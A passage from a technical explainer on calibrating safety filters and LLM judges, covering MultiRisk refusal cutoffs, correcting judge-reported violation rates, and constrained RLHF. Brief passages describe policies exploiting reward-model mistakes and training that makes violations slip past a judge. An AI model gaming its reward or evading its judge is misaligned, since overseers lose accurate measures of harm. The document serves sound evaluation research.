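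Suppose a developer has 100 calibration answers, a violence filter with a budget of 5% and a privacy filter with a budget of 10%, and every refusal costs 1. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. The judge scores all 100 answers for violence and privacy.
2. MultiRisk looks for the lowest violence cutoff that meets the budget, since a lower cutoff refuses more answers. To be cautious, it adds one imaginary refusal at the maximum cost. With k real refusals, the condition is (k + 1)/101 ≤ 0.05, so k is 4.
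3. It sets those four answers aside and repeats the search for privacy on the other 96. The condition is (k + 1)/101 ≤ 0.10, so k is 9.
4. The system applies both cutoffs to new answers.

A simpler version, MultiRisk-Base, leaves out the imaginary refusal and would refuse 5 and 10 answers.

If refusals vary in cost, MultiRisk also calculates a second, higher violence cutoff, which it uses only to find a safe privacy cutoff. It does this because a higher violence cutoff lets more answers reach the privacy filter, which can raise the cost there. To get the second cutoff, MultiRisk reduces the budget slightly, by (V_max − V_min)/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration answers and V_max and V_min are the largest and smallest possible costs.

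Joshi and colleagues prove that the expected cost of each filter on a new answer is then within its budget. The proof assumes that the new answer and the calibration answers are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The scores must also be finite, the costs must lie between known limits, and the highest allowed cutoff must meet the budget. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set can still give cutoffs whose expected cost exceeds the budget.

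The filters also use nearly all of their budgets under stricter conditions, including continuous scores and costs above zero. With three filters, costs between 0.5 and 1, and 500 calibration answers, the third filter's expected cost is at most 0.035 below its budget.

None of this requires accurate scores. A filter with random scores would meet its budget by refusing random answers.

### The three-constraint experiment

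Joshi and colleagues tested the method on answers from Alpaca-7B to prompts from a Safe RLHF dataset, with 500 answers for calibration and 500 for testing. Two of the three scores came from Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier. One averaged its probabilities for violent crime, indiscriminate weapons and self-harm, and the other averaged those for non-violent crime, defamation and privacy. The third score was perplexity, which is high when the model assigned low probability to its own words. The method replaced any answer that failed a filter with "Sorry, I can't answer that."

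The cost of each refusal was how unhelpful a reward model rated it. The researchers varied one budget at a time from 10% to 50% of the highest cost in the calibration set. On average over ten random splits of the data, both versions of MultiRisk kept all three costs close to their targets.

They also did better on the objective than Learn Then Test, an older method that guarantees with a chosen probability that its limits hold, and is more cautious when there are several limits. The objective was the total unhelpfulness of the answers users received. A refused answer adds nothing to that total, so refusing more answers always lowers it. Part of the advantage may therefore come from using more of the refusal budgets. Nobody labeled the answers that passed, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm the filters stopped.

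The two versions behaved almost identically with 500 calibration answers, but they differed in a simulation with only 20. About 1% of the answers had a cost of 90 on the second filter, and the rest cost between 0 and 1. With a budget of 0.23, MultiRisk-Base had an average cost of 0.67, because most sets of 20 contained no answer with a cost of 90. The full version had an average cost of exactly zero. Its imaginary refusal alone added 90/21, or about 4.3, so no cutoff met the budget, and the algorithm fell back on the highest one, which blocks nothing. This keeps refusals within budget by switching the filter off, which is a poor outcome if the filter is meant to stop harm.

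A developer who wants to limit harm can reverse the one-filter version. People label the calibration answers, and the loss is 1 when a harmful answer passes. The developer then picks the highest cutoff for which (harmful answers that pass + 1)/(n + 1) is within the budget. With 500 labeled answers and a budget of 5%, at most 24 harmful ones may pass. Under the same exchangeability assumption, this limits the expected share of answers that are harmful and reach users.

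### Scores can be relabeled, but costs can't

MultiRisk uses the scores only to decide which answers lie above a cutoff, so transforming the scores without changing their order leaves the same answers blocked, at the same cost. Cutoffs have to be recalibrated for each new judge, and if a judge's probabilities are all too low but in the right order, calibration finds a lower cutoff.

The relabeling must also come after any averaging. Suppose one answer has probabilities of 0.9, 0 and 0 in three categories, and another has 0.4 in each. Their averages are 0.3 and 0.4, so the second answer looks worse. Squaring each probability before averaging gives 0.27 and 0.16, so the first answer looks worse.

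Squaring the costs, by contrast, can change the result, as it did for policies A and B. Adding a constant also affects the result, although it didn't for an ordinary budget that moved by the same amount. Only refused answers have a cost here, so adding 1 to every cost raises the average by the share of answers refused, which depends on the cutoff. In the experiment, the reward model produced negative numbers, and the researchers subtracted the lowest calibration value to make the costs nonnegative. The zero point of the cost scale therefore depended on one extreme refusal in the sample.

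### Correcting the rate a judge reports

A cutoff turns scores into flags, and the share of flagged answers is the judge's reported violation rate. Two error rates connect it to the true rate θ. Sensitivity, Se, is the share of real violations that the judge flags, and specificity, Sp, is the share of clean answers that it leaves unflagged. The reported rate p combines correct flags and false alarms:

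p = θ × Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp)

Solving for θ gives:

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The formula requires Se + Sp to exceed 1, which means the judge must be more likely to flag a violation than a clean answer. If a judge with 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity flags 18% of answers, the true violation rate is 0.03/0.75, or 4%, and more than three quarters of the flags are false alarms.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate |
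|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87% | 6.5% |
| 90% | 85% | 4.0% |
| 90% | 83% | 1.4% |
| 90% | 82% | 0% |
| 80% | 85% | 4.6% |

A two-point error in specificity changes the corrected rate from 4% to 1.4%, while a ten-point error in sensitivity changes it only to 4.6%. Almost all the answers are clean, so even a small change in the false-alarm rate has a large effect on the share of answers flagged.

The same equation converts a budget for the true violation rate into one for the reported rate. With these error rates, a true limit of 5% becomes a reported limit of 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.05, or 18.75%. Applying the 5% limit directly to the reported rate would set an impossible target, because even a policy with no violations would have a reported rate of 15%. Han's isotonic map made a similar correction to probabilities during training.

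### How many labels the correction needs

The formula comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, presented at ICML 2026, adapt it to language-model judges and add a confidence interval. For n answers that only the judge has labeled, m₀ clean answers labeled by people and m₁ labeled violations, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

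[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

The judge can label as many answers as the developer likes, so the term with n soon becomes negligible. In the example, 100 clean answers and 100 violations give a standard error of 4.6 points, which is larger than the corrected rate. Reducing the standard error to one point takes about 2,100 clean answers.

Lee and colleagues need fewer labels because they first collect a small pilot set, for example ten clean answers and ten violations, and then divide the remaining labelling between the two kinds to make the interval as short as possible. In the example, the best split is about 29 clean answers for every violation.

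People could instead label a random sample and ignore the judge. With a true rate of 4%, that takes only 384 labels for a standard error of one percentage point, so this judge is too inaccurate to be worth correcting. If its specificity were 99%, about 130 labelled clean answers and 20 labelled violations would give the same standard error, with less than half as many labels. On Chatbot Arena, Lee and colleagues found that none of the judges they tested was accurate enough for correction to beat human labels alone, although stronger judges came closer. The correction did reduce bias there and in simulations.

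The formula's main strength is that the labeled set needn't have the same share of violations as the policy's answers. Suppose half of the labeled answers are violations. The example judge flags 52.5% of them, overstating the rate in that set by 2.5 points. Subtracting 2.5 points from the reported 18% gives 15.5%, nearly four times the true rate of 4%. The formula still gives 4%, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets. Lee and colleagues show that, of the five estimators they compared, only this one stays unbiased when the share of violations differs between the two sets.

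The method also extends to scales with more than two grades. Instead of sensitivity and specificity, the developer uses a table of how often the judge gives each grade to answers of each true grade. With the corrected share of answers at every grade, the developer could calculate the average cost under any cost rule, though each extra grade needs its own labels. If the judge's errors depend on something like answer length, the developer can correct each length band separately.

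### Constrained maximum likelihood

The formula ignores the share of violations in the labeled set. That is sensible when the developer chose the mix, but wasteful when the labeled answers are a random sample, because that share is itself an estimate of θ. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use both kinds of information. They choose the values of θ, Se and Sp that make all the observed labels most likely, by maximizing:

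n₁₁ log(θ Se) + n₁₀ log(θ(1 − Se)) + n₀₁ log((1 − θ)(1 − Sp)) + n₀₀ log((1 − θ)Sp) + N₁ log p + N₀ log(1 − p)

For example, n₁₀ counts answers that people called violations but the judge did not. N₁ and N₀ count the judge's flagged and unflagged answers in the much larger set without human labels.

With few human labels, the best-fitting error rates can be implausible. The method therefore keeps sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) within intervals calculated from the labeled answers, which have a 75% probability of containing the true value. These intervals narrow as labels accumulate. They can introduce some bias, which the researchers accept in exchange for less random error.

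In one test, the researchers estimated how often Alpaca-7B gave unsafe answers to Safe RLHF prompts, with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. The constraints lowered the estimate's mean squared error by about 9% compared with the best existing methods. Sorting answers into groups by the judge's confidence and fitting each group separately lowered the error by more than 30% when labels were scarce. On a dataset of toxic comments, where they estimated a classifier's error rate, the constraints lowered the mean squared error by up to 9% and the grouping lowered it by up to 23%.

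If squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, a 9% reduction is equivalent to having about 10% more labels, and a 30% reduction to having about 43% more. The grouping therefore seems to matter more than the constraints.

Shen and colleagues also find that a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate matters (1 − θ)/θ times as much as an equal error in the assumed sensitivity, or 24 times as much when θ is 4%. Their proofs treat the assumed rates as fixed, but the full method estimates ranges for them from labels that it then reuses, so the evidence for the full method is experimental.

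### Proxy points as an earlier way to choose a limit

These corrections help enforce a limit that someone has already chosen. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) instead used measurements of quality to choose the limit in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. Training on a reward model often improves real quality at first and then damages it, as the policy learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The paper uses the term "proxy point" for the reward at which quality starts to fall.

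They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, with two rewards. One measured how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. In place of human judgment, they used an average of other automatic measures of language quality and diversity. When they trained on either reward alone, this average rose and then fell.

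Because the two rewards were correlated, the best limits for using them together differed from the proxy points found for each one separately. The researchers fitted a surface to the quality measured at each combination of rewards and used its highest point as the limits. They then trained with two versions of the constraints. One kept each reward at or below its limit, while the other held each reward exactly at its limit and otherwise kept the policy as close as possible to the original model. They also developed a search that adjusts the limits during a single run. They report that the constraints improved the final quality.

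Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, reimplemented the exact-limit version with larger models. They used Alpaca-7B as the policy, reward models with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters for the training reward, and an 8-billion-parameter "gold" model in place of people. They ran unconstrained training several times and chose the most cautious proxy point.

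The constraint held the training reward near the limit, but the gold reward kept changing. Training was also unstable, and answer length varied unpredictably. A turning point found on one training run may therefore not apply to another. However, the test isn't an exact replication, because Dai and colleagues used a single learned reward and changed how the multiplier was limited. They were also comparing the method with their own.

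### Why labels from an old policy can fail

The same experiments show that a reward model's accuracy depends on which answers it rates. Dai and colleagues called an answer unsupported if it contained a token that was extremely unlikely at that point, judging by the reward model's training data. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs of supported answers, but on only 58.1% of unsupported pairs. Guessing would give 50%. Two repeat runs showed smaller but clear drops. Unsupported answers became more common as training went on.

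This is one reason a correction fitted to one policy's answers can fail on another's, as in Landesberg and Narayan's tests. For MultiRisk, answers from before and after training are no longer exchangeable. The sensitivity and specificity formula can handle a change in how common violations are, but not a change in what they look like. If training teaches the policy to avoid alarming words, for example, the judge raises fewer false alarms but also misses more of the remaining violations.

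| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 50% |
| Specificity | 85% | 92% |
| True violation rate | 4% | 10% |
| Reported rate | 18% | 12.2% |
| Rate corrected with the old labels | 4% | 0% |

(The formula gives −3.7% in the last cell, which the method raises to zero.)

Violations have more than doubled, while both the reported rate and the corrected rate have fallen. A confidence interval would not reveal the problem, because it accounts for the uncertainty from having too few labels but not for the labels being outdated. A negative estimate is at least a sign that the error rates have changed.

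The developer therefore needs fresh labels on the trained policy's own answers, both to correct the rate and to set the cutoffs again.
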